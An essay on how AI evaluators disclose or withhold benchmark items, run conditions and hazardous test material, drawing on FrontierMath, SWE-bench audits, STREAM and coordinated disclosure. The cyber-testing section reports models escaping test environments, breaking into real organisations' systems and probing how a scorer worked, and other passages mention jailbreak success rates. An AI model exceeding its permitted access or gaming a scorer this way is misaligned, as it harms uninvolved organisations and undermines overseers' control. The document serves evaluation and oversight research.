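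The Fed also has powers that few AI evaluators share. It collects detailed data on each bank's loans and trades, and its supervisors eventually dealt with the macro hedges. An outside evaluator rarely sees a developer's training data and usually has no authority to demand it, so it may never learn that a developer trained on a published scenario. Publishing test conditions is therefore riskier for the evaluator than for the Fed, and the evaluator has to use fresh tests, with conditions the developer hasn't seen, to catch much of what supervisors would catch at a bank.

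## What secrecy hides, and what it fails to protect

An unseen test is useful only if it is correct. When an evaluator withholds a test, readers have to trust the evaluator to find any mistakes in it. Publishing the test lets more people look for mistakes but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

### Errors in a private test and a public one

FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics benchmark, had an undisclosed sponsor and many errors. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't disclose OpenAI's funding until late December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Readers could then judge that score more cautiously, but they still couldn't look for wrong answers because they had only a few sample problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected the errors, which affected 42% of the problems (roughly 140).

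An evaluator can let outsiders check a few of its problems and keep the rest secret. If 42% of the problems have errors, a random sample of 12 will contain about five faulty ones, and the chance that all 12 are sound is about one in 700. Epoch AI now publishes 12 problems, though a sample is a reliable guide to the rest only if the evaluator picks it at random. Specialists would need hours to check each problem, but a dozen is manageable.

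SWE-bench Verified was public, but its audit was similarly delayed. The benchmark consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model has to repair the code, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after hiring programmers to screen the problems, and anyone could download the problems, repairs and tests. OpenAI published its audit eighteen months later, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%.

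The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is the contamination that private test sets are meant to prevent. Although SWE-bench Verified was public, people were slow to find its faults.

The two error rates aren't comparable, because 42% applies to all of FrontierMath and 59.4% applies only to problems on which models were already doing badly. Because OpenAI started from failures, its audit was well suited to finding tests that are too strict, but it would miss tests so lenient that they accept a bad repair. Governor Barr warned the Federal Reserve about the same bias in banks' comments on stress tests.

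Publication mattered more after the audit, because other teams can repeat OpenAI's work, extend it to the other 362 problems, and recalculate old scores without the faulty problems. Outsiders can't do any of this for most of FrontierMath, so they have to take Epoch AI's word that the corrected answers are right.

### What a private test does better

A broader comparison comes from McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They read the public documents of 26 language-model benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it, along with 196 countermeasures. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives a benchmark credit for the risk that its countermeasures remove:

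$$\text{credit}=\sum_f s_f\left[1-\prod_{m}(1-a_m)(1-b_m)\right]$$

Here $s_f$ is the severity of problem $f$, from 0 to 1. Each countermeasure $m$ against that problem cuts its likelihood by a share $a_m$ and its severity by a share $b_m$. Every problem starts with a likelihood of 1, the worst case. For example, the risk that developers learn a test by running it repeatedly has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which cuts the likelihood by 70%, so it scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for this problem. WinoGrande, a public language benchmark, scores 0.

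The 26 include the private and public versions of the original ARC-AGI, which allows a fairly direct comparison. McGregor and colleagues convert the credits to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Quality | ARC-AGI private | ARC-AGI public |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity: scores stay meaningful over time | 52 | 9 |
| Correctness: scores aren't biased | 76 | 69 |
| Comprehensiveness: items cover the stated task | 44 | 44 |
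| Consistency: random variation is small | 62 | 62 |
| Intelligibility: users understand the result | 69 | 63 |

Keeping test items private gives benchmarks a large advantage in longevity and little else. It does nothing for comprehensiveness, which is among the weakest qualities across the 26 benchmarks. Sixteen of them had no safeguard against defining a task more broadly than their items could cover. A published list of scenario types would help readers notice this problem, even if the items stayed secret.

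These scores measure precautions rather than errors, so a 76 for correctness doesn't mean someone checked the answers. The severities and reductions are also expert estimates. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 countermeasures. AILuminate came first overall with a mean of 74, and McGregor and colleagues disclose that it shares an author with BenchRisk.

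Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a test is private. BenchRisk accepts evaluators' statements about their own practices without requiring evidence. FrontierMath wasn't among the 26 benchmarks it scored, but a reader who scored FrontierMath from its documents in November 2024 would probably have given it credit for keeping the test from developers. McGregor and colleagues say that sharing data with a paying partner would cancel that credit, but a scorer can only account for sharing they know about.

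### A simulated market for private tests

Private tests are also supposed to make scores a better guide to what users will experience. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), published in October, explored this by simulating a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 rounds, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers and funders respond. Language models make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

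Each simulated AI system has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark gives each area a weight, which developers have to infer from its general description and their scores. Apart from random noise, the score is

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_k c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the system's ability in area $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight. Customers' satisfaction depends on the same abilities but on the customers' own weights. The researchers subtract satisfaction from the score, giving most influence to customers whose needs resemble what the benchmark tests. A positive gap means that the benchmark promises more than those customers get.

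Making every benchmark private shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which cover instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. On those three, the gap widened in all ten runs in which language models made the decisions. With fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

The clinical benchmark gives knowledge 65% of its weight. But across all the benchmarks, reasoning has about 26% of the weight and knowledge 16%, so developers invest more in reasoning and their systems become better at it. The private version of the clinical test then shifts some weight from knowledge to reasoning.

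Suppose a system scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning, ignoring the other four areas. With weights of 65% and 35%, its combined score is 60.5. If the private version weights the two equally, the score is 65. If a hospital's satisfaction is 57 in both cases, the gap between the score and satisfaction grows from 3.5 points to 8, although neither the system nor the hospital has changed. On a test that mainly measures reasoning, the same kind of shift gives more weight to the systems' weaker areas, so scores fall and an inflated score moves closer to users' experience.

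In this simulation, "private" mostly means that the hidden test measures a different mix of skills from the public one. When Dave and colleagues hid the tests but kept the weights the same, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, which is close to chance. With fixed rules, the new weights directly caused 93% to 96% of the change in the gap, and on 11 of the 13 benchmarks the researchers detected no effect from changes in the systems' abilities. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how developers respond to secrecy. It better illustrates what can go wrong when a hidden test stops matching its description.

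The researchers acknowledge several limits. The simulation uses one shift in weights to represent memorised items, training on similar tasks and deliberately difficult private items, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers also chose the six areas and estimated what customers need. If they count only the customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results reverse. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When the market started with an additional test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened under fixed rules, though the gap for instruction following still did. The simulation covers only markets in which leaderboards influence decisions, and the researchers haven't tested whether any real benchmark has the problem. They offer the result as a hypothesis and say it doesn't predict any real market.

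An evaluator can guard against this fault by checking that its private items test the mix of skills given in its public description. MLCommons attempts something similar by making its practice and official sets statistically equivalent. Outsiders can't confirm the match while the items are secret, so checking it is a good task for an independent reviewer who can see them.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

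In 2026, a fault in a private test environment harmed uninvolved organisations. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests the hacking abilities of new models for AI developers. It builds simulated networks around fictional companies and asks a model to find hidden information there. Some of these environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and models used the connection to enter the systems of real organisations.

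Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first cases on 30 July. The company had searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access. These runs affected three organisations, which the models had targeted or reached indirectly. In one case, Claude accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was false. OpenAI and Meta then disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests.

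Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced its customers' disclosures to a single scenario in which a fictional company's name matched a real web domain. It said such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But Anthropic had written that its three incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name. Both accounts could be partly right if several scenarios had the same unintended internet connection. Irregular could settle the matter by publishing a date and a scenario label for each affected run, without revealing the scenarios' contents.

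Critics made a similar complaint in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. He added that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular gave no total number of incidents and no dates for its corrective measures.

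The company had also declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected. Google was. In September, after a Wall Street Journal report, it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular said it had notified the affected developers in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* The silence therefore kept the information from the public but not from Google. Google told the Guardian that it had seen no need for a public statement because the models had caused no damage, according to Antena 3's Romanian news report *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*.

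### Would published run conditions have exposed the fault sooner?

Nobody can rerun these events with a different disclosure policy, so any answer is an inference. It depends heavily on what Irregular and its customers would have published:

| Information published before July 2026 | What it would probably have revealed |
|---|---|
| Intended run conditions | Nothing, because they would have listed "no internet access" |
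| Network access measured before each run | The fault itself, to the testers first |
| Names of the fictional companies | The matching domain, to anyone who searched for it |
| Full transcripts | The fault, but in practice only to readers with software to search them |

The testers needed to measure their internet access, because an ordinary list of run conditions would only have repeated their mistaken belief about it. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A duty to publish the measured access would have helped mainly by forcing someone to measure it.

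Publishing the company names could have exposed the matching domain, but not the incidents in other scenarios. It would also have given later models a way to recognise the test. Transcripts contain the most evidence but are hard to use. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a person would have to read about 16,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have an even chance of seeing one. According to Irregular, the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run.

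A commentary in SC Media proposes a more practical record. For every run, the tester would log the date, the version of the environment, the network access the environment actually had, the targets, and the model's safeguards. If the tester later found a fault, it could tell each customer which runs the fault had affected. Irregular now promises its customers clearer documentation of each test's set-up, assumptions and parameters. Testers would share such records only with their customers, but they could publish most of the contents without revealing the scenario.

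Accurate run conditions don't make a test safe either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, so they could work as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reported that AISI recorded 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had told the models which systems they could attack but not how they could use the internet. It noticed the activity within three days because its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Some of the activity in Irregular's tests, by contrast, went unnoticed for months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and has since tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring.

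The evidence is strongest for disclosing actual incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start its own search on 23 July, and it identified its three incidents the next day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the same fault on 29 July. Within eight days, a public report about a different failure at a different company had led to the discovery of problems that dated back months. The US government now encourages such reports. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with two security agencies, lists sharing information publicly as the last of its ten voluntary practices.

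Outside reviewers can help even before they begin work. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to its transcripts. While assembling them in August, it noticed a set that its first search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

The closer study also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, the company had described the incidents as more like operational failures than model failures, largely because the models kept saying that their targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When Anthropic reran parts of the most worrying transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has released that transcript,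 so other researchers can dispute the new explanation too.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see evaluation data, source code and unreleased models. This lets experts check tests that OpenAI keeps private. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and controls their access, so readers also need to know what the reviewers asked to see and whether they were free to publish what they found.

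### A government study that never appeared

The evaluators discussed so far had at least a technical or commercial reason to withhold information, such as keeping test items out of training data. A US government study seems to have remained unpublished for political reasons. In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the country's technical standards, ran an exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers spent two days looking for weaknesses in several AI products. They found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

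NIST never published the report. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirmed this, dated the decision to January 2025, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies was also very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the claim of a political motive rests on accounts from people The Decoder doesn't name.

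In May 2026, the Commerce Department also removed a web page about its agreements to test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft, less than a week after announcing the agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). This is a much smaller loss because the announcement was already public.

The unpublished study criticised the test as well as the products. Participants had organised their work using NIST's own framework of AI risks, and they reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. In July 2025, the administration's AI plan called for more exercises like this one and for revisions to the framework. Testers preparing such exercises could have used the report to avoid the vague categories. Some of the 139 techniques may have been too dangerous to publish in detail, but that would not have justified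 withholding the criticism of the framework.

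## Scenarios that could help an attacker, and what reporting rules allow to be withheld

The unpublished NIST report mixed possibly dangerous techniques with harmless criticism of a framework. Many tests of dangerous abilities contain a similar mixture, so evaluators have to decide which parts to publish.

### The item, its description and the failure rate

A question about biology or chemistry, with its answer, may supply a missing step toward a weapon. An attack prompt, which gets a model to ignore its safeguards, works for anyone who copies it. A list of the conditions under which a named product fails shows a saboteur what to bring about. In each case, the evaluator can publish the whole item, describe it, or give only the rate at which the system failed:

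| Material | Whole item | Description only | Failure rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical question | May teach a missing step | Usually harmless, but may draw attention to a dangerous topic | Suggests which model to ask |
| Attack prompt | Works as soon as someone copies it | Helps a skilled attacker write a new one | Suggests which product to attack |
| Condition under which a product fails | Gives the exact settings | Often enough by itself | Little use unless it names the condition |

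An evaluator can describe a test question as "troubleshooting a virology experiment" without giving an attacker any knowledge they lack. But if the evaluator published the sentence "the forecast misses by 24,000 megawatts when these weather stations fail in a cold spell," an attacker would need only a way to disable the stations. Withholding the test items would then do little to protect the utility.

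Publishing a failure rate gives attackers the least information, but even a low rate can let a persistent attacker succeed. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, about 2.8% of attempts got a model to break its rules. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts.

Publishing a failure rate helps attackers most when they couldn't measure it themselves. Anyone with an account can try a hundred prompts on a chatbot in an afternoon. But few people outside a utility can find out how its forecasting model responds to broken thermometers, so a saboteur could learn something new from a table of errors for each weather station. The evaluator could give that table to the utility and publish the results without naming the stations.

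### Notice, repair and publication

Software companies have faced this problem for decades, and many now follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible, which has a fixed period to repair it before the researcher publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team waits 30 days after the release so that users can install it. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, which gives companies a reason to act.

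A weakness in a language model may have no quick fix. Programmers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, but whether a model complies with a harmful request depends on billions of numbers that nobody can correct one by one. Within days, the developer can add a filter that blocks the reported prompt, but a reworded prompt may get past it.

The same attack may also work on many products. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple attack template for chatbots worked on AI agents too, after minor changes. A researcher with such a template would have to notify several developers and wait for the slowest. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download can't repair the copies people already have.

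AI researchers could keep the deadline but withhold some details until the failure is fixed. After 90 days, they would publish the kind of failure, its rate and the developer's response, but keep the working prompt private until the developer's fix also stopped reworded versions of it. A developer then couldn't keep a failure secret by leaving it unrepaired. For a utility, the notice period would give engineers time to hold more spare generating capacity, even if installing backup thermometers took a year.

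### Tests that leave the hazard out

Some test designers avoid the problem by choosing questions they can discuss more openly. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, checks whether models can work out what went wrong in laboratory experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the testing of a new AI model, the test covers methods with some potential for misuse but excludes explicitly hazardous material. A score therefore measures relevant knowledge but doesn't show whether a model could guide someone through an attack.

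Readers can learn a lot about this test without seeing its questions. It has 279 questions, of which 172 need images. Human experts scored 21.1% on the other 107. Scores are low partly because each question has four to ten statements and an answer must match the key exactly to count as correct. Someone who guessed true or false for each statement would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten statements.

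The *Beam Model Technical Report* also includes results from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Readers can tell from that one-sentence description that the test bears more directly on the danger, even though the description doesn't name a pathogen.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published every question in their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, they objected that developers' tests of dangerous knowledge were private and covered only a few routes to harm, so outside researchers had no common way to measure whether a safeguard worked.

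The questions cover knowledge close to the hazard, which may be a precursor (something a person would have to learn first), a neighbouring topic, or one component of a larger whole. Li and colleagues removed sensitive information and anything that US export controls cover. They also left out some areas of biology because even listing those areas in public would have been unwise. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

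Publishing WMDP let Li and colleagues and other researchers work on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Li and colleagues' own method lowered WMDP scores while mostly preserving general ability. They say that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a plan, and that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. But a low score becomes weaker evidence once developers train against the public questions, because a developer could remove exactly the knowledge that WMDP covers and leave related hazardous knowledge in the model.

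Outsiders could also look for errors. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Justen's finding that models' scores on the biology questions levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some answers in the answer key are wrong.

AgentHarm tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues, from Gray Swan, AISI and several universities, wrote 110 tasks in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each task has four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint. Of the 440 versions, the researchers released 44 for tuning and 264 for testing, and keep 132 private.

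The private tasks protect the test from contamination, and there is no sign that they are more dangerous than the public ones. The researchers run them only on models whose developers can't record the questions. They limit the danger instead by giving the agents imitation tools, so a fraudulent email reaches nobody, and by keeping real names and addresses out of the tasks. The imitation tools also make the tasks easier and less realistic, so a high score isn't direct evidence that an agent could do the same harm in the real world.

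All three tests measure the danger itself somewhat less accurately so that they can be more open. A government that wants to know whether a model can help with an actual weapon needs a more direct test, and it would have to keep most of that test secret.

### What STREAM requires and exempts

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting on tests of that kind. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the threat a test is meant to detect, the number of questions, how answers are marked, the safeguards in place, the uncertainty of the score, and how human experts performed. The criteria apply only to the report, so a developer could meet all of them by honestly describing a bad test.

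A report must include at least one example question with an answer, but the developer may black out major parts of both. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which some of the gaps are labeled with the kind of text removed, such as the name of a pathogen or the steps of a protocol. The labels on the longest passages also give an approximate length. The example also places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers can judge how hard it is without learning how to answer it.

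Developers may also omit methods for getting around safeguards if at least one third party has seen them. More generally, they lose no credit for leaving out sensitive information if the report confirms that they shared that specific information with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and if the independent party provides a statement about it.

The second condition matters because the exemption is broad. It covers anything that developers believe could threaten national security, reveal proprietary methods or "otherwise be inappropriate to share publicly." A developer could use that last phrase to withhold almost any embarrassing detail from the public, but would still have to show it to someone else.

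### How much developers reported

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The results varied between developers and between tests:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
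|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | The test it reported best | 11 of 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | The tests it reported best | 5 of 19 |

For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to challenge the grades. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they weren't neutral about its value. They deliberately chose reports with more detail than most. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the grades reflect what developers did without it, not whether developers would follow it now.

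Security concerns explain few of the gaps in these reports. On the virology test, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no score for human experts. The other two reports gave the experts' scores but no labelled intervals. Neither figure would help an attacker, and each developer left out something a competitor had published.

There were seven criteria that no report met. One of them requires an example question, although the standard allows heavy redaction and OpenAI had published redacted questions in 2024. Reed and colleagues would also have accepted a third party's statement in place of sensitive details, but no report met any of the seven criteria that way. The Claude report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning, and one redacted example would have helped them.

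The virology test also shows how much the question format can matter, even though disclosing it is harmless. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models with the harder format it recommends, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Because OpenAI had named its format, readers could see that the two comparisons used different ones.

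### Missing settings that pose no hazard

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a common record for evaluation results, based on 52 papers about evaluation practice and refined through interviews with 12 practitioners and policy specialists. The record covers a test from its design to its maintenance, including hidden test sets, contamination, gaming and access to the data. Evaluators may leave fields blank, so they can use the record without disclosing hazardous information.

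Reuel and colleagues used software to fill in the record for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, drawing on public databases. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the developers had provided none of these settings and the outside testers had provided 16.6%. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the items the researchers checked.

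These figures may overstate the secrecy, because a setting that appears only in a developer's PDF could be missing from the databases. A limit on output length can't help anyone build a weapon, and most of the missing information in this count was probably left out because nobody required it or took the trouble to record it. A blank field would be more useful if evaluators had to state whether the missing information was hazardous, commercially sensitive or not recorded.

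Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic now advises developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. The advice comes from Anthropic's 13 November post, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." Developers run some safety tests with the usual safeguards off, and they can disclose this without helping attackers as long as they don't explain how to turn the safeguards off.

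Scoring rules belong in that documentation too. According to Business Standard, Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of responding badly to each message would fail about 18% of ten-message conversations. A reader who didn't know the rule could mistake the 18% for the share of bad responses.

### Transcripts and the regulator's copy

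NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for language-model benchmarks, covers more than settings. Under the draft, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), evaluators should consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to ask for evidence of reliability as well. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They want reports to show how results vary when a model repeats a task, gets reworded instructions, or receives errors from its tools. Repeated runs would separate failures that recur on the same tasks, which users can plan around, from unpredictable ones, as with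 Pasch and colleagues' simulated robot.

They also argue that nobody can properly check an agent's safety without transcripts. On a customer-service benchmark, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, a pattern the final scores would not have shown.

There is a good case for publishing transcripts of customer service tests, but a transcript from a weapons test would contain the question and perhaps a dangerous answer. Listing the rewordings that defeat a safeguard would also give attackers working attacks. Evaluators of hazardous abilities can still publish how much results varied between runs and let a smaller group read the transcripts.

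Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report covers how they tested for severe risks and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public receives at most a summary, from which developers may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

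Random selection prevents a developer from sending only its best examples, but five samples are likely to reveal only common faults. If 42% of a test's items were faulty, as in FrontierMath, the chance that all five samples were sound would be about 7%. If 5% were faulty, that chance would be 77%. The code lets the AI Office ask for more samples.

Each of these rules covers some of the six layers that an evaluation can disclose:

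| Layer | What the rules request | Main reason to withhold some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario types | STREAM: the threat and the ability tested. Evaluation Cards: the test's goals. NIST's draft: its objectives | A few topics are too sensitive to list |
| Generating code | Evaluation Cards: how the evaluator developed the items | It can produce many new hazardous items |
| Scenario parameters | STREAM: whether the example is typical in difficulty. Princeton's proposal: results for each kind of variation | They may identify a product's weak points |
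| Test items | STREAM: one example, with redactions. EU code: random samples for the regulator | They may teach a dangerous step |
| Run conditions | STREAM, Evaluation Cards, NIST's draft, the EU code and Anthropic's advice: the test's settings | They may include ways around safeguards |
| Failures and transcripts | STREAM: scores and a sample answer. NIST's draft: item-level results and transcripts. EU code: sample outputs for the regulator | They may repeat the item or contain a dangerous answer |

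The reporting rules are most consistent with each other on run conditions, which are mostly safe to publish. Zhao and colleagues propose reporting the parameters of every item, but none of the rules clearly requires this.

### When a hazard exemption protects a reputation

Developers usually decide for themselves what is too dangerous to publish, and they have other reasons to keep a test private. A test question that might help an attacker may also be badly written, and the safeguard that failed may be one the company has advertised. When the details are redacted, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld them for security or to avoid embarrassment.

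Narrower exemptions would reduce the problem. A rule can always require developers to disclose the number of questions, the answer format, the experts' score and the share of items with errors, because these don't help anyone make a weapon. For other details, a rule can require developers to label every redaction with the kind of material removed. STREAM's example labels only some of its redactions. A rule could also give each redaction an expiry date, an idea borrowed from coordinated disclosure, after which the developer would have to justify it again.

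Independent reviewers can also check whether a redaction is justified, but much depends on the terms they work under. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of Anthropic's account of its own risks. They disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions.

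The disclosure lets readers judge how independent the review was. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned that a review existed, so published reviews alone can't show how often companies suppress criticism. Announcing each review before it starts would solve this, provided the reviewers could also say whether the company had blocked its publication.

Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check whether its argument followed from the evidence it presented, but not whether the underlying tests were sound. They expect the terms of future reviews to differ, since Anthropic has announced broader access for outside evaluators. A reviewer who has to vouch for a redacted test needs to see the questions, the answers and a random sample of transcripts.

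Government institutes are an obvious choice for this work because they can handle classified material and don't depend on developers for income. But they too can have reputations to protect, as the unpublished NIST report suggests. Two reviewers with different employers, each free to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, would be harder to silence than one. However, each additional person who reads a dangerous item makes a leak more likely.
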